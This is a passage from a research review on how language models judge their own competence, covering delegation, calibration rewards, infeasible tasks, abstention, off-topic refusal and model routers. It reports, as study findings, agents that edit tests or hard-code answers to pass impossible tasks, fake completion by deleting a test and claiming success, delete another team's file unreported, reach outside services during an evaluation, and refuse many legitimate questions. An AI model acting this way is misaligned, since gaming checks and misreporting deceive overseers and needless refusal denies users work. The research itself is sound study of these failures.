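The mathematics questions came from three collections: school word problems, competition-style problems and a difficult American competition called AIME. A model could do well by delegating anything that looks like AIME. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each collection, so that it delegated the same number of questions from each but chose them at random. Macro F1 for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and the six models' scores fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.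 The models can therefore distinguish between questions within a collection, but recognising broad levels of difficulty could account for most of Qwen3-1.7B's gain from 0.53 to 0.80.

The decisions also reflected the particular model's abilities to some extent. The researchers measured how often two Qwen3 models and OLMoE, a model from another developer, solved each of 722 programming problems. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen3 models' decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates. After controlling for their own success rates instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. But one other model's success rate is an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for models in general. Using an average over several models would be a tougher test, since Blandfort and Pawar found that such averages predict a model's strengths well.

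The self-assessment training also transferred to some extent to programming, which it had not covered for either Qwen3 model. Macro F1 on the programming problems rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the smaller model, and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger. Before training, the models delegated at most two of the 722 problems. Afterwards, on a subset with difficulty ratings, they kept at least 95% of the easy problems but only 11% to 33% of the hard ones.

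Transfer between mathematics and science was less even. Models trained on science scored 0.78 and 0.79 on mathematics, almost as well as models trained on mathematics itself. When models trained on mathematics were tested on science, the smaller scored 0.63 and the larger scored 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected from random decisions at a suitable overall rate.

Even imperfect self-assessment can be useful when a small model runs on a user's device and a large one runs in the cloud. Yang and colleagues let the small model select which of the 490 mathematics questions to send to the far larger Qwen3-235B.

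| Small model | Questions sent to the cloud | Accuracy, small model alone | Accuracy, same number sent at random | Accuracy, small model decides | Accuracy, everything sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 69% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

Qwen3-1.7B sent a fifth of the questions and got half the improvement that sending all of them would have brought. The decision took about half a second.

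A model that can recognise its own limits cannot necessarily predict whether delegating will help. In a separate science test, Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49% of the questions, and on 19% of the questions both it and a larger Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters failed. Even if the smaller model had delegated only the questions it would get wrong, about two in five of those delegations to the larger model would not have helped.

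### Rewarding honest percentages

If a model states a percentage instead of just choosing whether to delegate, each user can apply their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence q. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards guessing just as most benchmarks do, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

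reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. Stating the true chance earns p² on average, which rises with p, so the model earns most by also choosing the answer most likely to be right.

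The Brier penalty alone would not work, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty could favour the same strategy even when combined with a reward for correctness. An honest model with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

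Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
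|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also improved the AUROC, so the model did more than lower all its confidence percentages to match its average accuracy. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests most of the benefit came from the calibration reward.

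The average error on the other six sets was 21 percentage points, which is still too large for a user who wants to apply a threshold directly. The model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

This method largely avoids the problem of outdated labels because it scores each percentage against the answer in the same response. The results the model learns from therefore improve as the model does. However, supervised training also caused damage here. In a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The examples raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy in other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without them.

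The model states its confidence only after working out an answer, so the method cannot save the cost of a failed attempt.

### Accuracy and consistency

Yax and colleagues trained ten models to forecast their accuracy before answering. Each model received an add-on that predicted the probability the model would assign to the right option of a multiple-choice question. The original model still answered the questions, so training could not change its ability. The correlation between forecasts and accuracy rose from almost zero before training to 0.73 on topics held out from training.

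That is a large improvement, but the forecasts often followed something other than accuracy. The researchers also measured consistency, or how strongly a model favours one option:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88. A forecaster that relied on consistency would be very confident about an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

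Models trained on medical questions made this mistake on new medical topics. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

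The likely reason is that the arithmetic test closely resembled the training data. The models were trained on harder multiplication and other simple sums, then tested on simple multiplication. When the researchers tested the same models on medicine or general science, the forecasts followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the forecast tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

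On the medical and general exam questions, models learned early in training to base their forecasts on how consistent their answers were, which was in effect a general skill. Later they learned their accuracy on individual training questions, which did not carry over to new topics.

Consistency is still a useful guide, but like repeated sampling, it misses the mistakes a model makes every time. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such mistakes on its own, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so this remains a conjecture about stronger models.

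These results do not necessarily contradict the transfer that Yang and colleagues report, because the two studies tested different things. Macro F1 measures whether a model delegates the questions it fails, but does not separate failures where its answers vary from those where it repeats one wrong answer. A model that had learned only to detect when its answers vary could therefore score well in a new subject. Sampling five answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B and measuring their agreement gave a macro F1 of 0.78 on mathematics, close to the trained model's 0.80. On science, it gave 0.75, well above the trained model's 0.64.

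The kinds of question differ as well. In open-ended mathematics and programming, difficulty is often visible in the question, and a model that cannot solve a problem may well give a different wrong answer each time. In multiple-choice medical questions, a widespread misconception can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that the ability to recognise difficult questions and inconsistent answers transfers between subjects, but the ability to recognise consistent mistakes does not. Researchers could test this by taking the questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in all five attempts and measuring how often a model trained in another subject delegates them.

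### Forecasts at every step of an agent's work

Agents face another difficulty, because an attempt can go wrong at any point. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. In the main experiment, the agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. During training it tried each task six times. Every step in an attempt had the same label Y, 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the reward for a stated confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)². Other, smaller rewards encouraged the right format and discouraged the agent from giving every step the same extreme number.

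An agent can report high confidence on successful attempts without being able to tell how an attempt is going, because the task may be easy or the step number may predict the outcome. Suppose half of all attempts succeed after 10 steps and the other half fail after 50. Every step after the tenth then belongs to a failure, and a rule that lowers confidence by one point per step has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information about the work itself. In ALFWorld, such a rule reached 0.82 over all steps, while the trained agents reached only 0.74 to 0.80.

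Hathidara distinguished between these explanations by comparing different sets of steps. The table gives the AUROC for the untrained agent and the range for agents trained with four versions of the reward. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number is uninformative.

| Comparison | What can raise the score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | Task difficulty and progress of the attempt | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
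| Average confidence on different tasks | Task difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Progress of the attempt | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, over all steps | Progress of the attempt | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training clearly improved the first score for all four rewards, but there was no detectable gain when attempts at the same task were compared. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but apparently no better at noticing that a particular attempt was failing. The evidence on that second point is limited, because only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

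Training improved the agent's confidence estimates from the first step of an attempt, before it had received any response to its actions. In a probe of 64 tasks where it always chose its most probable output, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of every task. After training, the AUROC at the first step was 0.64 to 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and 20% for all attempts.

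The calibration error also fell, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts are long, so only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A forecaster that gave every step the same low probability could make much of the same improvement.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised the agent's AUROC for telling apart attempts at the same game during the first three steps only from 0.48 to 0.51. That is still about chance, and an agent rewarded only for using the right format reached 0.52. A user could reasonably consult the confidence of an agent trained to recognise its limits before letting it start a task, but would need some other way to decide when to stop it.

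## Recognising tasks that cannot be done

Researchers have to label the limits of skill separately for each model, but a task that is impossible for every model needs only one label. The first three cases in the table are impossible for every model. In the fourth, the model may be able to do the task but should decline it.

| Case | Example | How researchers can create test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No answer exists | A program must return 4 for a certain input and must also return 5 for it | Add a requirement that contradicts an existing one |
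| Information is missing | A dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight | Delete part of a question that has an answer |
| A tool is missing | An agent must pay for an order but has no payment tool | Remove a necessary tool |
| The task is outside the job | An assistant for scheduling medical appointments gets a mathematics question | Use questions from an unrelated exam |

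A model could recognise every infeasible task and still be badly overconfident about its skill at feasible ones. An agent can notice that a payment tool is missing by comparing the job with its list of tools. But a hard software repair may come with every file and tool it requires, with nothing in the request to show that it is too hard for a particular model.

### Missing tools

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made infeasible tasks out of tasks that agents had already completed. Their method, FeasiGen, has four steps:

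1. Agents based on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt a task with a fixed list of tools.
2. If all three succeed, the researchers record which tools each one used.
3. They remove every tool that all three used.
4. They give the task and the shortened list to the model under test, which should stop.

If T is the full list and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools used in the three runs, the model under test gets

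T′ = T \ (S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃).

Suppose three agents are each asked to pay for an order. One looks up the order, converts the currency and pays. Another looks up the customer and pays, and the third looks up the order and pays. The payment tool is the only one all three used, so the researchers remove it.

A tool that every agent used may still have a substitute that none of them chose. Two annotators therefore checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 268 were infeasible. The other 15 (5.3%) were mislabelled. In eight of those, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

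The method turned 2,327 tasks from four public collections into 1,036 infeasible ones. The instructions told each model to judge first whether its tools were sufficient, and to reply "STOP" if they were not. The instructions also ruled out workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model did not stop. The table gives averages over the four collections for six of the nine models. One collection consists of customer-service tasks, which involve long conversations with shoppers and airline passengers.

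| Model | Success rate with all tools | False continue rate | False continue rate, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

The models had similar success rates, but their false continue rates differed by a factor of three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate when all the tools were available, yet it continued on more than half of the infeasible tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping on infeasible tasks, but it failed about half of the original tasks. Runs that continued used two to five times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

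Models would probably stop less often in ordinary use, since few users ask an agent to check feasibility first. But some of the false continues may have been harmless. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 of them, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers to public benchmarks. However, their count of infeasible tasks that models "correctly completed" doesn't support this. It equals the number of false continues for every model, so they seem to have counted each failure to stop as a correct answer.

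The researchers also split the work between two models, a planner that breaks the task into steps and identifies the tools it requires, and an executor that carries out the plan. With GPT-5.5 as its planner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false continue rate fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. Much of that fall came from GPT-5.5 being better at recognising infeasible tasks, since its rate was 23.5% when working alone. But planning also seems to help when the same model assesses feasibility. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when working alone, but on only 2.6% or 4.1% as a planner, depending on the executor.

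These pairs never attempted the feasible tasks, so nobody knows how often they would stop without a good reason. A planner that stopped every time would have a false continue rate of zero. If 5.3% of all 1,036 tasks were wrongly labelled and still feasible, that would be about 55 tasks. The best pair continued on only 28 tasks in total, so it would have stopped on at least about half of those it could have continued.

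### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. The questions fell into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
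- the situation lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

The researchers made some of these by deleting text. For example, if a word problem said that Ann has twelve apples and gives away five, they might delete everything except the final question, "How many apples does she have left?"

A model could pass by admitting it did not know, asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise. Another language model marked the responses, and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones.

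Training models to reason made them worse at declining questions that cannot be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Abstention also dropped in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. The models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

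The likely cause is that a model trained only on problems with answers never earns a reward for pointing out that a problem has none. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer results are mixed. In the tests with missing tools, Cheng and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the false continue rate from 76% to 61% for one model and from 72% to 58% for another, but raised it from 40% to 45% for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services to the user when it should have stopped. The instructions in these tests asked for a feasibility check, which may have directed the reasoning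 towards whether the task could be done. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Requests outside the assistant's job

Companies often turn a general model into a specialised assistant by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants in *OffTopicEval*. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should and should not do, and supplied a reply for requests outside its job.

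The researchers then gave every assistant 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a language model disguise each question as part of the assistant's job, without changing the underlying problem. A scheduling assistant, for instance, might get an equation to solve in a story about booking an appointment. Each assistant also got 50 questions that it was supposed to answer. The table shows results in English for five of the models.

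| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Taken together, Qwen, Llama and Gemma failed to refuse 12% of off-topic questions when they were asked plainly and 83% when they were disguised. The models evidently relied on how a request looked, much as detectors of unfamiliar input do. However, most users have no reason to disguise a question, and Qwen refused nearly all of the plain off-topic ones.

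These results have little to do with competence. If a clinic has deployed a model only to schedule appointments, the model should decline to solve an equation even if it can. The information it needs to make that decision is in the system prompt, and Lei and colleagues found that directing models back to that prompt increased refusals of off-topic questions by 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and by 27% for a smaller Qwen-3 model. Such reminders could not help a model recognise which equations it will get wrong.

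### What agents do instead of stopping

An agent that does not stop may try one approach after another until it runs out of attempts, or it may make the task look finished. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents do the latter. It takes programming tasks that come with automatic tests and changes the tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result.

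The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by violating its instructions. On software repairs adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short, self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Suppose an agent is told to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The agent can edit the test, or add a line that gives the wrong answer for 7 alone. It can also return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. If two tests need different results for the same input, the function can count its runs and return a different answer the second time. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and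 o3 used all four tricks.

The cheating rate leaves out agents that kept trying and failed, so the share of agents that did not stop may be higher. But the set-up caused some of the cheating. An agent that submitted a failing program got feedback and had to try again, up to a limit of ten submissions. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Apparently, GPT-5 could recognise many of the impossible tasks and flagged them when it had the option. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

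The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the short conflicting problems, it cheated 92% of the time when asked simply to implement the function and pass all the tests without modifying them, and 1% of the time with the strict instructions described above. On the software repairs, stricter wording only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%.

Newer models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

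Gray Swan describes these as ordinary tasks, so the rates measure a tendency to cheat, not the ability to recognise an infeasible task. One scenario that Faisal describes comes closer to testing that ability. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. If there was no safe way to free enough space, the agent should have reported that instead, but the task may well have had a safe solution.

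Agents also fake completion in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests. A competent programmer could probably have done the conversion, so agents may hide their own lack of skill in the same way they hide that a task is impossible.

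Impossible tasks can also arise by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable. According to a Chinese news article, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

### Refusing tasks that are possible

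A system that stops too readily avoids these problems but refuses tasks it could do. Lei and colleagues gave models a single score for accepting suitable questions and refusing off-topic ones. Mistral 24B scored highest in English, with 80% against 78% for Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of the suitable questions. In Hindi it refused 97% of the disguised off-topic questions but also 51% of the suitable ones, so much of its apparent caution was a general tendency to refuse.

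The score gives equal weight to the two kinds of question, although an assistant normally gets far more suitable ones. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests are suitable, and half of the other 50 are disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral would answer about 6 off-topic requests and Qwen about 18, but Mistral would also turn away about 255 suitable requests, compared with 9 for Qwen. Mistral's extra refusals might be acceptable if one off-topic answer could do serious damage, but most companies would probably choose Qwen.

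Needless refusal was less of a problem in the other tests that measured it. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested rarely abstained on questions that had an answer. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person, the agents did only slightly worse on the original, feasible tasks.

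## Routers that choose a model from the request

When a task is too hard for one model, a system may not have to refuse it, because another model might succeed. A router picks a model for each request before any model has attempted it. Its main purpose is to save money by sending a request to an expensive model only when a cheap one is likely to do worse. To do this well, it has to predict which models will succeed, so a router is also a judge of competence. (Cascades, which let a cheap model try first and then check its answer, are a separate design.)

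### How a router decides

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, describe the usual design, which has three steps:

1. A text encoder turns the request x into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. From these numbers, the router predicts each model's accuracy r̂(x, m) and the cost ĉ(x, m) of its answer. One simple method, nearest neighbours, averages each model's results on the most similar past requests.
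3. The router chooses the model m with the highest value of r̂(x, m) − λĉ(x, m).

The cost penalty λ sets how much accuracy a dollar is worth. Suppose the router estimates that a cheap model has a 70% chance of success at a cost of 0.1 cents, and a strong model has a 90% chance at 2 cents. Each model's score is its chance of success minus λ times its cost. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, λ is 5 per dollar. The cheap model scores 0.695 and the strong one 0.80, so the request goes to the strong model. If a right answer is worth 5 cents, λ is 20 per dollar, the scores are 0.68 and 0.50, and the request goes to the cheap model.

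With λ = 0, cost doesn't matter. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) shows that as λ grows without limit, the rule always picks the cheapest model. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) proves that a rule of this form is the best possible for a given average budget if the predictions are accurate.

RouteLLM, by Isaac Ong and colleagues, is one of the best-known early routers. It chooses between one strong and one weak model. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), it learned from people's votes on pairs of answers to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would win. In 2024 Qitian Hu and colleagues released RouterBench, a record of how 11 models answered more than 30,000 questions and what each answer cost. Researchers can use it to test a router without running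 the models again. None of the routers that Hu and colleagues trained did better than choosing at random between cost-efficient models.

### Why the hardest requests can go to the cheapest model

The rule above escalates a request (passes it to a stronger model) when the gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost. It won't necessarily escalate the hardest requests, because the stronger model may be only slightly more accurate on them.

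Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, derive this from the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. A language model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty d with probability

σ(θ − d) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d))

If the strong model has ability θ₁ and the weak one θ₂, the gain from escalating is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

The table gives the gain for θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.

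| Difficulty d | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |

The gain is largest where its slope is zero, which requires σ′(θ₁ − d) = σ′(θ₂ − d). Because σ′ is symmetric about zero, this happens only when d is halfway between the two abilities, here at d = 1.

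An efficient router with a tight budget therefore sends both the easiest and the hardest tasks to the weak model, because the strong model would raise the chance of a correct answer by only four percentage points at d = −3 and at d = 5. The user almost certainly gets a right answer to the easy task and a wrong answer to the hard one.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth of their test questions than when they escalated the hardest fifth. They also simulated a router given the exact difficulty of each question, which sent the hardest questions to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to the small model gpt-oss-20b. At the three budgets they report, it scored 1.9 to 6.4 points lower than a random mix of the two models at the same cost.

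The higher cost of long answers adds a second distortion. Suppose escalating one question raises its chance of success by 20 points and costs an extra cent, while escalating another raises it by 40 points and costs an extra ten cents. With λ = 5, only the first is worth escalating (0.20 > 5 × 0.01, but 0.40 < 5 × 0.10). In tests by Wang and colleagues, escalating the 20% of questions with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of escalating the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price.

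Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the objective. They argue that users would want the better model to attempt a hard question even if it will probably fail, and they propose rewarding routers for sending such questions to it. They acknowledge that their claim about what users want is a judgement. Another remedy would be to tell the user that no available model is likely to succeed, but the usual objective does not reward routers for doing so.

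### Tests of commercial routers

Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, from programming and mathematics to office work and Humanity's Last Exam. They gave each router the text of each question, recorded which model it chose, and ran that model themselves. For comparison, they chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so the average cost matched the router's. The table shows each router's best setting, with 95% margins of error.

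| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random mix, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| OpenRouter | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Microsoft Azure | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| Orca | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

None of the 14 settings beat the random mix. The gap for vLLM's router was within the margin of error, and several other gaps were just outside it. vLLM's router also had an advantage because the researchers set it up with results from their own training questions.

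The random mix did well mainly because Gemini 3.7 Flash is so accurate for its price. It was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. The published figures imply that Flash alone would have got about 81% of the questions right for about $6 per thousand, roughly matching the most accurate router setting at a twentieth of the cost. The researchers chose this pair after seeing how all 26 models in their study had performed, and an ordinary customer would find it harder to pick such a good pair. However, no router beat a random mix of two models from its own selection either.

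The researchers all work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and present their own router, but they report that it is no more accurate than the random mix. The comparison is slightly unfair to some products, because OpenRouter's routers pick models that are popular for each kind of task, and vLLM's router isn't designed to save money. Each model answered each question only once, and benchmark questions may differ from what customers ask.

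Wang and colleagues identify four patterns behind the poor results:

- Difficulty blindness. Harder questions were barely more likely to go to abler models. For the router with the strongest link, if two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability, the harder one went to the abler model 59% of the time.
- Length reversal. Questions with long answers tend to be harder, but five settings tended to send them to cheaper models.
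- Semantic matching. Most routers sent nearly all questions from one source to the same model, however much the questions varied in difficulty.
- Poor selection of models. Most routers chose among many models that were neither the cheapest nor the best at their price. Orca used 96 different models on the 800 questions.

The usual objective rewards the first three, since a question's source and answer length are easier to predict than its difficulty and can save as much money. For the fourth, the researchers calculated how well a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty could do with different numbers of models. With two models, it was never more than one point worse than with the best larger selection.

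### Routing by task type

If routers mostly recognise the kind of question, a fixed table that assigns a model to each kind might do the same job. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from one part of *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark of 33 models and 21 sets of questions. The best single model scored 68.0 and the best router 71.9. A table that sent every question in a set to the model that had done best on that set scored 73.1. Perfect routing would have scored 91.6, though that figure counts a question as solved if any model the router could choose got it right, even by luck.

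Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tried to remove some of this luck. Fourteen models answered 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, and 5.4% of the scores changed, so he counted an answer as right only if the model got it right both times.

| Method | Questions right, of 294 | Cost per run |
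|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 | $7.69 |
| Fixed table by task type and language | 262 | $3.33 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 274 | – |

Perfect routing would answer 29 more questions correctly than the best single model. Choosing the most accurate model for each task type would gain 21 of those, and also choosing by language would gain two more. That leaves six for a router that reads individual questions. The table Lee adopted gains only 17, partly because it uses the cheaper model where a difference in accuracy did not appear in both runs.

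These accuracy gains may be overstated, because Lee built the table from the same 294 questions he tested it on. Each combination of task type and language had only 14 questions, so the model that did best on them, out of 14, may have been lucky. Wang and colleagues found little specialisation among their models. A single ability score for each model predicted its results almost as well as a formula with eight further dimensions. When they built a table from training questions, tested it on new ones and charged every answer at its model's average cost, the table did no better than random routing. The saving in Lee's study is more convincing than the accuracy gains, because the table cost 57% less than the best single model, while its cost varied by about 15% between runs.

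Anyone who uses a fixed table has judged in advance which model is best for a kind of work. The system then sends every request of that kind to that model without assessing the individual task.

### When a router always makes the same choice

Some routers' choices barely depend on the request. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on RouterBench with increasing budgets. As the budgets grew, the routers sent more questions to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model, until several sent it nearly all of them. A router that always picked the cheapest model with a right answer would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

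This is known as routing collapse, and Lai and colleagues trace it to how routers score models. They split each score into the model's average over all questions and an adjustment for the question at hand. Suppose the averages are 85% for a strong model and 70% for a cheap one, and the adjustments never exceed five points in either direction. The strong model's score is then always at least 80% and the cheap one's at most 75%. Once the budget allows, the router picks the strong model every time, even for questions that both would get right.

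They tested this explanation on questions that an expensive and a cheaper model answered equally well. A router based on regression favoured the expensive model 97.6% of the time, and 98.6% of the time when it used only the averages. With only the adjustments, all three kinds of router they tested this way favoured the expensive model close to half the time. Their own router, EquiRouter, learns to prefer the cheaper model when two are about equally good, which reduces the waste while keeping useful information about which models are better overall.

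Routers can also learn to send almost every request to the cheapest model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three routers to pick the smallest of four Gemma 4 models that would answer a request well. The smallest model was the right choice for 79% of the training requests, and the routers learned to choose it almost every time, so they were right 79% of the time. A router that received random numbers instead of information about the request did equally well. When the researchers gave the rarer choices more weight in training, the router used all four models but made the right choice only 42% of the time.

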